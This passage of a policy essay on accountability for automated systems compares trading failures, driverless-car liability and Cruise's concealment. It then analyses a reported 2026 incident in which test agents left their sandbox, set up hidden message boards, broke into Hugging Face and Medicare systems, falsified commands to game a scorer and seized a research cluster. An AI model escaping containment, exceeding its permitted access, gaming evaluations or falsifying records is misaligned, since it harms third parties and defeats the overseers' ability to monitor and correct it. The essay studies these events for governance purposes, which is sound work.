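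The follow-up was not severe either. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator obtained attestations (formal assurances that a firm will put something right) from two of the ten firms and had sent no further data requests as of September 2025. If the rules did improve the controls, regular questions probably helped more than the threat of fines.

### Who answers for a car without a driver?

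Driving is a better comparison for AI agents than trading in one respect, because a badly driven car hurts strangers, while a runaway trading algorithm mainly hurts the firm that runs it.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Each car must have a *technical supervisor*, a natural person who can switch it off remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres. The supervisor is not expected to prevent collisions. When the car reaches the limits of what it can do, it must put itself into a "minimal risk condition" by stopping in the safest place available with its hazard lights on. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, who has plenty of time to decide because the car has already stopped.

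The company or person that runs the car, known as the keeper, must arrange for its supervision and pays for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. The keeper must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes and after crashes and near misses, including the software version and any outside commands the car received. The AI Act requires less of most high-risk systems, whose logs need not show who intervened.

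Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more of the responsibility on the maker. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if a company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is on. They must take over if the car signals them to and gives them time, and they become responsible again if they ignore the signal. A car with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator.

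The company doesn't take on the driver's criminal liability. Regulators can fine it, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act's main criminal offences for companies are giving regulators false safety information and withholding safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt. The company must nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it shares. Victims claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then pursue whoever was at fault.

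As written, this is the clearest transfer of liability from an overseer to a provider in any of these laws. Its effects are not yet known, because the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

### What cars record and what companies report

Since July 2024, every new car in the EU has had to carry an event data recorder, which keeps a few seconds of data around a crash, including speed and braking. A United Nations regulation requires a second recorder in cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane. This recorder logs when the driving system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it.

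Such a recorder shows whether the person or the machine was driving, which matters a great deal for liability. But an investigator needs the maker's data to find out why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian.

The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving systems. Instead, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, issued a general order in June 2021 that requires makers and operators to report crashes involving these systems. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed together, if they were in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies initially had to report a serious crash within a day of learning of it. In June 2025 NHTSA extended that deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes.

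The reports are limited as evidence because they don't include how far each company's cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone, and because a company can ask NHTSA to keep its description of a crash confidential. Still, companies must file them by a deadline, and the Cruise case shows what happens when a company evades that duty.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from two Californian agencies. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and started its normal response to a crash, which was to pull over. In doing so, the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

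No overseer could have stopped the car in those few seconds. It was carrying out a safety procedure much like the one that German law requires, and the procedure made the injury worse. An automatic safeguard depends on accurate information about what has just happened, which Citigroup's warning also lacked when it could not find the value of the basket.

The car's cameras and sensors had recorded the dragging clearly, and many people at Cruise knew of it by the next morning. That day Cruise met the regulators and tried to show them the video over a poor connection, but its staff did not mention that the car had moved again. Its written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

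On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the taxi pull over. Its chief executive resigned that month, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives in December.

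The official penalties came later and were small. California's utilities regulator, which had issued the other permit, fined Cruise $112,500. In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and a period of closer reporting. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, paid $500,000, and agreed to terms that let it avoid a conviction. In December General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

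Losing its permits hurt Cruise most, although General Motors also blamed the cost of growing the business and the competition. Cruise lost the permits partly because it misled regulators, which is rare among the cases here. Knight and Citigroup failed to prevent harm, whereas Cruise was also penalized for concealing it.

### After Cruise

The evidence on whether other companies became more candid is limited and mixed. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

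Waymo, now the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, looks better on disclosure than Cruise did. In January 2026 one of its cars braked hard and hit a child at low speed near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said it contacted NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation. Waymo may have learned from Cruise, or it may always have been the more careful company.

Disclosing a fault promptly doesn't guarantee that it will be repaired quickly. In the autumn of 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo updated the software, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars for another update. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

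Before July 2026, police in California had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. A state law now lets officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer. The law has been in force too briefly to show any effect, but it gives the company that can change the software a record of each observed violation.

### Brakes, limits and sanctions compared

People stopped the machine in both trading disasters, but at very different cost. At Citigroup, the trader who cancelled the order knew exactly what to cancel, and the algorithm was working slowly. At Knight, several people looked for a fault they didn't understand, and one of their attempts to fix it made it worse. Nobody had the chance to stop the Cruise taxi. A person with a stop function seems useful when the machine has already been slowed down and the person has been told what is wrong. German law builds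 this in by making the car stop first.

Automatic limits did the most to contain errors where firms had connected them to the orders. Knight lost $460 million with a limit that blocked nothing, while Citigroup lost $48 million after its limits blocked 94 percent of a much larger mistake. The errors were of different kinds, so these two cases can't prove that the limits explain the difference in losses, but a blocked order clearly can't add to a loss. In the fatal crash in Tempe, the Volvo's own emergency braking could not act because Uber had switched it off.

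The sanctions are harder to compare, because the firms lost money in other ways too.

| Case | Official fines | Other cost to the firm | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | $12 million | More than $460 million | A consultant reviewed its controls, which it had to repair; Knight had already merged |
| Citigroup | About $92 million | $48 million | Tighter limits, some of them within weeks of the error and before any fine |
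| Cruise | About $2.1 million | Its permits, then its taxi business | A software recall, and new leadership until the business closed |

Each firm repaired its systems after the harm, having passed up earlier chances or warnings. In 2013 the SEC's public order described in detail the danger of having no automatic limit on a firm's total exposure. Nine years later, Citigroup's London desk still had no limit on the total value of a basket. So firms did not reliably learn from another firm's punishment, and Citigroup did not even extend a safeguard from one of its offices to another.

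Withdrawing permission to operate affected Cruise far more than any fine, and did so within weeks, while the fines took a year or more. Most AI providers, including companies that sell general-purpose coding agents, currently hold no comparable permit that a regulator could suspend. European authorities will, however, be able to take a non-compliant high-risk system off the market once the duties on such systems apply.

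## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about provider conduct?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, was running the test and employed the people who were supposed to watch it, so it was both provider and deployer and had no customer to blame. If legal exposure makes providers careful, it should have made OpenAI careful here.

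In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full capabilities. Instead, it relied on keeping the agents away from the internet and from each other. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

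### Two weeks of warning

The trouble began well before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, agents in training found an unauthorised way to leave each other messages. The table traces events from then on, mainly using OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
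| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that they did not have to stop the run |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' access; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No known response |
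| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories | No response at OpenAI |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and trace the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI disclosed its role |

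Each command ran at machine speed, but fourteen days passed between the alert of 27 June and the break-in. By then the on-call staff knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using an internal service as a message board. Stopping that run would not have prevented the July tests, which were a separate batch, but asking why the agents were behaving this way might have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes from the technical report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

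Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who could not find their faulty system, OpenAI's staff found theirs and let it run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear on both. The people in charge of incident response also did not understand what the message board meant when they approved the restart on 7 July, although colleagues had seen it in use.

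### What the records showed, and about whom

OpenAI invited, but did not pay, two staff members of METR, an AI testing organisation, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices with 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

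They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for answers online, while Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

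The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing, and most transcripts were missing a small part of the activity. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had falsified because they expected the scorer to read them. Every falsification the investigators found was small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Because there was far too much to read, they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack, and they admit that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

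Records from outside OpenAI helped settle who was responsible. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events before it knew the source, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken the same ones. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. An auditor would want this kind of cross-check, but here it happened by luck and only after the harm.

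The public record of what people did is much thinner. Wijk and colleagues agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs, and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. The advice of 27 June therefore appears only in OpenAI's report, in one sentence about "on-call response staff". Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell who gave that advice, what they had seen or whether anyone senior reviewed it, whereas the regulator could show what TSB's chief information officer had read before he recommended the migration.

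### An email to Medicare

The agents had entered other organisations' systems before they reached Hugging Face. On 18 June an OpenAI model under evaluation accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of this in August, while reviewing past incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public later that month. OpenAI says its model accessed no personal health records.

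OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the access. It did not know about the access for at least the first six weeks, which was a failure of monitoring. It then chose to wait another 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and said it had learnt that informing people early is better "even with partial information".

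Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. This is a problem for anyone who relies on liability to deter providers, because when the victim cannot see the harm, the chance of detection depends on whether the provider checks its own logs and reports what it finds. OpenAI had by then confirmed access to at least five Australian government websites and told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data.

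The hearing gave Australia a forum that partly fits Bovens's sense of the term. The committee could question the company and pass judgment, and its chair called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable", but it could not impose a fine. It also did not question the person who ran the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Kwon, who attended as the company's representative, is senior enough to make promises on its behalf, but nobody has identified him as the person responsible for the tests.

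### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real targets. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the news agency Anadolu reported. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so the publicity around Hugging Face may have prompted it. METR had by then documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

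At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". But Anthropic told the public about its earliest breach roughly three months after it happened, so the company either detected the breach late or was slow to disclose it.

### What OpenAI changed, and why

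OpenAI has published far more about its repairs than Anthropic's testimony contains, and their timing gives some clues to the cause.

| Change at OpenAI | When | What had already happened | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped ExploitGym, then all training and use of the research model | 20–25 July | Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement; agents had control of an OpenAI cluster | Own judgment, in an emergency |
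| Paused one kind of training for models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run | By 26 August | Wide publicity; a more capable model, Astra, was on the way | Own judgment and publicity |
| Required monitoring of agents' reasoning, with a rule for pausing work after an alert | 26 August | The same | Own judgment and publicity |
| Promised to notify victims at once and to review tests back to November 2025 | 6 October | Albanese's announcement and a parliamentary inquiry | Publicity and the inquiry |
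| Offered four outside groups access to its internal systems | Reported 17 November | California had sued the day before | Unclear |

No authority had ordered any of these changes when OpenAI announced them. The first three came before the Senate inquiry and California's formal investigation, which both began in September, so neither can have caused them directly. But OpenAI may have expected investigations. Hugging Face had gone to the police before anyone knew whose agents were involved, and OpenAI had outside lawyers working on the case.

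The pause was the most expensive measure, and OpenAI says it brought significant costs and delays. The company attributes its stricter safeguards partly to the attack and partly to Astra's abilities, so it might have adopted some of them anyway. Customers seem to have had little influence. OpenAI said the attack had not affected their data or its products, and outsiders had the most reason to complain.

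OpenAI's new rule for alerts addresses what went wrong in June. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Someone must now justify letting a run continue, whereas before someone had to justify stopping it. Reaction time, *R*, would be about an hour plus the time the halt takes. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so a person could have stopped the agents in time. An hour is too slow to prevent a nine-second deletion, and the company is also working on automatic shutdowns.

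OpenAI's claim about its monitoring warrants some caution, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from its investigation, and they have not yet been tested on an incident that nobody had studied beforehand. The alert of 27 June also reached people, so better detection would have helped only if they had acted on it.

OpenAI's conduct before the attack is better evidence about deterrence than its conduct afterwards. It already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many training runs, but not of the tests that went wrong. Extending the monitoring to those tests would presumably have cost much less than a training pause. The company did not do so, even though the laws against hacking and the laws that California now invokes were already in force. Perhaps it thought an escape was very unlikely, or perhaps nobody weighed the risk against the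 cost. Deterrence can fail for either reason.

The evidence on outside evaluators is mixed. METR was calling for independent investigations in late July, and OpenAI gave METR and Redwood staff access weeks before any senator wrote to the company. The later programme would give Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Apollo may examine only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. The programme looks defensive because it was announced so close to the lawsuit, but negotiations with the four organisations probably began before the suit was filed.

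Inc. Russia also mentions reports that OpenAI has delayed another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company has not confirmed any link with the incidents, so the delay is weak evidence of caution.

### What the investigators have achieved so far

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman asking for answers and documents by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his charge that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and "let the evaluations continue anyway". It adds that the METR and Redwood assessment did not try to establish when OpenAI knew. OpenAI's technical report is better evidence for Hawley's charge, since it records the advice of 27 June. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, according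 to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Neither request seems to have produced public findings yet.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena the same month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta wants a court to impose penalties and make the company change its practices. No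 court has tested the allegations.

The suit names two OpenAI entities and up to 100 unidentified defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add parties later. Nobody has publicly blamed the on-call staff, so they have not become a moral crumple zone like the driver in Tempe, who was prosecuted when Uber was not. One reason may be that the driver's lapse was on film, whereas OpenAI has published its employees' decisions without their names.

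Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed on 18 November that her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that entered banks' networks, according to *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), a report on the Vietnamese news site Soha. Mayes has not named the banks or the other companies, and has not decided whether to bring charges.

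OpenAI's experience in California resembles the problem Arlen described, in which a company that looks for its own wrongdoing adds to its liability. OpenAI published a detailed report on the missed warnings, and missed warnings are now central to the state's case. The admission about 80 losses of control also came from the company. OpenAI's spokesman told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Other laboratories could conclude that it is safer to investigate and publish less.

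But California is also suing over what OpenAI held back. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a court penalises those responses and gives credit for the voluntary report, the lesson for other providers would be nearly the opposite. OpenAI denies obstructing anyone and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

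### Do the rules cover a test that escapes?

Nearly all of this happened in training runs and internal tests, and most laws on AI are written for products. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider puts a system or model on the market. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions does little to bring these incidents under the Act, because it concerns trials that a provider deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside.

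The research model behind most of the attack was never on the market, so the Act probably did not cover it. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU by then, the research exclusion no longer applied to that model, and OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it to the AI Office. But stolen credentials and copied code may not meet the Act's threshold for a serious incident. The Act could thus apply to one agent and not to another that did the same thing, depending on which model each was running.

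California's SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, which is an advantage over the AI Act, but its threshold for a critical safety incident is high. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that.

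Even if no one is harmed, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Agents that falsified their transcripts come close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not human supervisors, which is how Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning. California could reply that ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, and that OpenAI itself called the episode a "warning shot" about loss of control. The provider is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported, as it is under the AI Act.

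The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would probably not have covered the attack either. The agents pursued a goal nobody had set them and falsified records, which look like two of the incidents the bill lists. But the bill excludes structured tests, and ExploitGym was one. The department enforcing the law could argue that breaking into another company's live servers is no longer testing. Even then, the bill would not cover a research model that OpenAI never offered to anyone else.

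Exempting tests from reporting is sensible because laboratories need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and a duty to report every attempted sandbox escape would discourage them from doing so. The exemption could end when an agent touches a system that belongs to someone else, so that the victim learns of it whatever the model's status and however small the damage. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI now wants mandatory national rules that include incident reporting. OpenAI has an interest in rules that also bind its rivals, since a firm that reports incidents when its rivals don't will attract lawsuits that they avoid. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome this.

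The hacking bill that Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October seems to fit the July attack better than any of these rules. Its sponsors say a developer could be liable whether or not the model was for sale. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might hack, since it was running ExploitGym to measure how well they could, so the dispute would be about its safeguards.

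## Could the same duties work without a right to intervene?

The hacking bill that Hawley and Murphy announced would punish developers for missing safeguards without giving anyone the power to stop an agent. A law could go further and require logs, a named executive and strict liability, still without a right to intervene. If providers were as careful under that law as they would be with the right, the defence of intervention rights would justify those duties but not the right itself. This is the *separability objection*, and it challenges the defence's last premise, that firms would take less care under the same duties without the right.

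Existing laws already impose some of these duties without a right to intervene. The American market access rule requires written controls and a chief executive's signature, but gives nobody a right to halt trading. China's registration rules attach a person's name to an algorithm without giving that person the power to shut it off. The Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to pay compensation even if nobody was at fault.

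One way to test the objection is to remove the right to intervene and keep the other duties. In the invented case of the forged invoice, the overseer stopped the agent after it had sent €42,000 to a fraudster. Without her right, the agent would have carried on paying invoices, and the wholesaler would have lost its means of stopping it. But the log would still show that the provider had shipped the agent with permission to edit supplier records, so the case against the provider would be just as strong. A defender of the right therefore has to find something it adds to accountability that the other duties can't supply. There are four plausible candidates.

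### A breach that comes before the harm

An inspector can test a stop function before the system has hurt anybody. If the function is missing, the inspector has proof of a breach.

Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a serious harm, and victims trace a quarter of such harms to the provider. The provider then has a 0.25 percent chance each year of paying damages. If inspectors test every provider once every four years, a provider without a stop function has a 25 percent chance each year of being fined, a hundred times higher. For a provider indifferent to risk, a €1 million fine for the missing function therefore deters as much as €100 million in damages.

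The AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives uses this approach. A covered company that fails to keep a way to shut down its system would owe daily penalties even if no incident happened. But the bill does not expressly require companies to test the shutdown, and the department does not have to check that it works until after issuing an emergency order. A company that never tests its switch never discovers a defect, so the bill's 30-day deadline for fixing one never starts.

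Many organisations that use agents have not run such a test. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the data security firm Kiteworks, which found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 percent. The firm benefits from alarm about this, but the result is plausible.

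The weakness of this answer is that inspectors can test other safeguards just as easily. They can try to exceed a spending limit, or delete a dummy database and see whether the 48-hour delay applies. These safeguards also work at machine speed. A provider whose halt takes a minute could pass the stop test and still ship an agent that wipes a customer's data in nine seconds.

One advantage of a halt over a limit is that it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the mistake. A limit on order size would not catch an agent that sends customers' files to the wrong people, but a halt would interrupt it if the mistake went on long enough. The drill also shows whether the firm knows where its agents are running. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now exists at every level, from phones to data centres, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it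 down". Knight Capital lost most of its money while its staff were looking for the faulty system.

All of this supports a duty to have a working way to stop an AI system, but it doesn't show that any particular person should have the right to use it.

### Who could have stopped it?

When a harm lasts for days, a court will want to know who could have stopped it. If a document had authorized one person to stop OpenAI's ExploitGym run on 27 June, investigators could now ask that person why it continued.

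The question is harder when one company's AI is built into another company's software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut the AI down. If the contract doesn't settle this, the vendor and the customer can each say afterwards that they were waiting for the other to act.

A right to intervene doesn't create fault by itself, because its holder may choose not to use it. Courts rarely blame people for failing to act unless they had a duty to act, such as the deployer's duty under the AI Act to suspend a system it has reason to think is dangerous. But nobody can fairly owe a duty to stop a system they have no power to stop. The separability objection therefore fails, at least in part, because a law that removed the power would have to remove the duty too.

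This answer is weak when an AI causes harm at machine speed, because nobody lets a harm continue if it is over before anyone knows of it. The answer is stronger when the same harm happens repeatedly. If an agent deletes one customer's database in nine seconds, the people at the provider may be blameless. But if they learn of it and the same release deletes another customer's database a week later, they had a week to withdraw the release. Only the provider can withdraw it, and an overseer at one customer may never hear about deletions at the others.

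A person can also have formal authority to intervene but be unable to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals a day, or about one every minute and a half over eight hours, and approves freezes that should not have gone through. The book argues that the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight design failed, and that the organisation stays accountable under data protection law whoever approved the proposals. It also notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent works for and the person who reviews its proposals. Until one does, the claim that having the power to stop something helps to establish fault rests on older cases, such as those against American food executives.

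### A reason to demand information

A person who may have to stop a system has good reason to ask what it is doing. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) goes further and calls the powers of review and intervention "inseparable", because people can't keep control of something they can't review.

An overseer needs information to intervene sensibly, but auditors, insurers and accident investigators all receive information without any power to stop what they are examining. A law could likewise give an overseer access to an AI system's logs without a right to intervene.

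The right to intervene may add a standard for how much information is enough, namely whatever an overseer needs in order to act. This is a more concrete test than "transparency". Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider's instructions to describe the oversight measures, including those that help people interpret the system's output. Corrêa and colleagues describe such transparency duties and human oversight as functionally related, because an overseer can't do her job with a system she can't understand. Gaube and colleagues list what an overseer needs, including access permissions, domain knowledge and a correct picture of the situation.

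The same standard requires less when the agent acts quickly. If no on-screen information could help a person stop a nine-second deletion, a provider can argue that she needs none. A customer deciding whether to use the agent has a much stronger claim to information, because he can still act on it. He would want to know how the agent responds to a credential error and whether it will use access tokens that nobody gave it.

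People with grounds to ask questions may also fail to ask them, as the case of TSB's chief information officer showed. Corrêa and colleagues add that the AI Act doesn't require providers and deployers to work together on oversight measures before a system goes into use, when questions would be most useful.

### Someone outside who can complain

If only the provider's staff can stop a system, only they will notice that the stop function is broken, and they may prefer to say nothing. A hospital with the right to stop a pump has its own grounds to complain when the button fails, even if no patient was hurt.

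The clearest example is European data protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, or the review is only a "token gesture". Corrêa and colleagues report that the EU's Court of Justice likewise emphasised, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that human involvement must be able to influence the outcome. A loan applicant who gets a token review can therefore object to the review itself, without proving that the refusal was wrong.

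This kind of right still works when a machine acts too fast for anyone to stop it, as long as someone can reverse the effect. For example, if a computer refuses a loan in a millisecond, a person can still grant it the next day. The right helps much less when someone's data or money is already gone.

People can also complain without a right to intervene, though. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, notes that the AI Act lets affected people complain to market surveillance authorities and obtain explanations of decisions that significantly affect them. Neither depends on a power to intervene. The right to intervene adds a party who regularly uses the intervention function and so finds out when it doesn't work.

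The American proposals differ on who would hold the power to intervene. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). No outside party would have a right to insist that a company use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill in September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

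The FRONTIER Act puts the power to intervene outside the company. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a Commerce Department official could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The agent's speed matters much less because the order goes to the company. California's suspension of Cruise's permits changed what the company did next, though it came far too late to help the woman under the car. However, the Act's threshold is so high that the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met it.

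### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have debated a moral version of this problem for more than twenty years. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally, a machine's maker transfers control, and with it responsibility, to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down the house, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

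Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself using what it has learned on Mars. The technician gave no command, and the programmer could not have predicted what the vehicle would learn, so neither seems responsible. Matthias also holds that people can't supervise a machine that processes too much, too fast, such as the controller of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. Society can give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility for what they do.

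If Matthias is right, a right to intervene can't close the responsibility gap when an AI acts too fast for a person to stop it. An overseer who learns of a deletion after it has finished is in much the same position as the technician. Giving her a button and then blaming her would be the injustice he wants to avoid. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reaches a similar result through its definition of an overseer, who must be prepared for the task and able to monitor and intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks. Someone who is always too late doesn't meet this definition.

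### Control that starts earlier

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look for control in a different place. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* is mainly about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" but could not say what it meant. The paper sets two necessary conditions for it.

The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and the relevant facts in its environment. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave good answers for the wrong reason and would have failed on a husky in the snow.

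The second is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

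Tracing doesn't require anyone to react in the moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be in control at a distance in space and time, whereas some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They also argue that tracing does more than help find a culprit, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. This is close to what defenders of the accountability function want.

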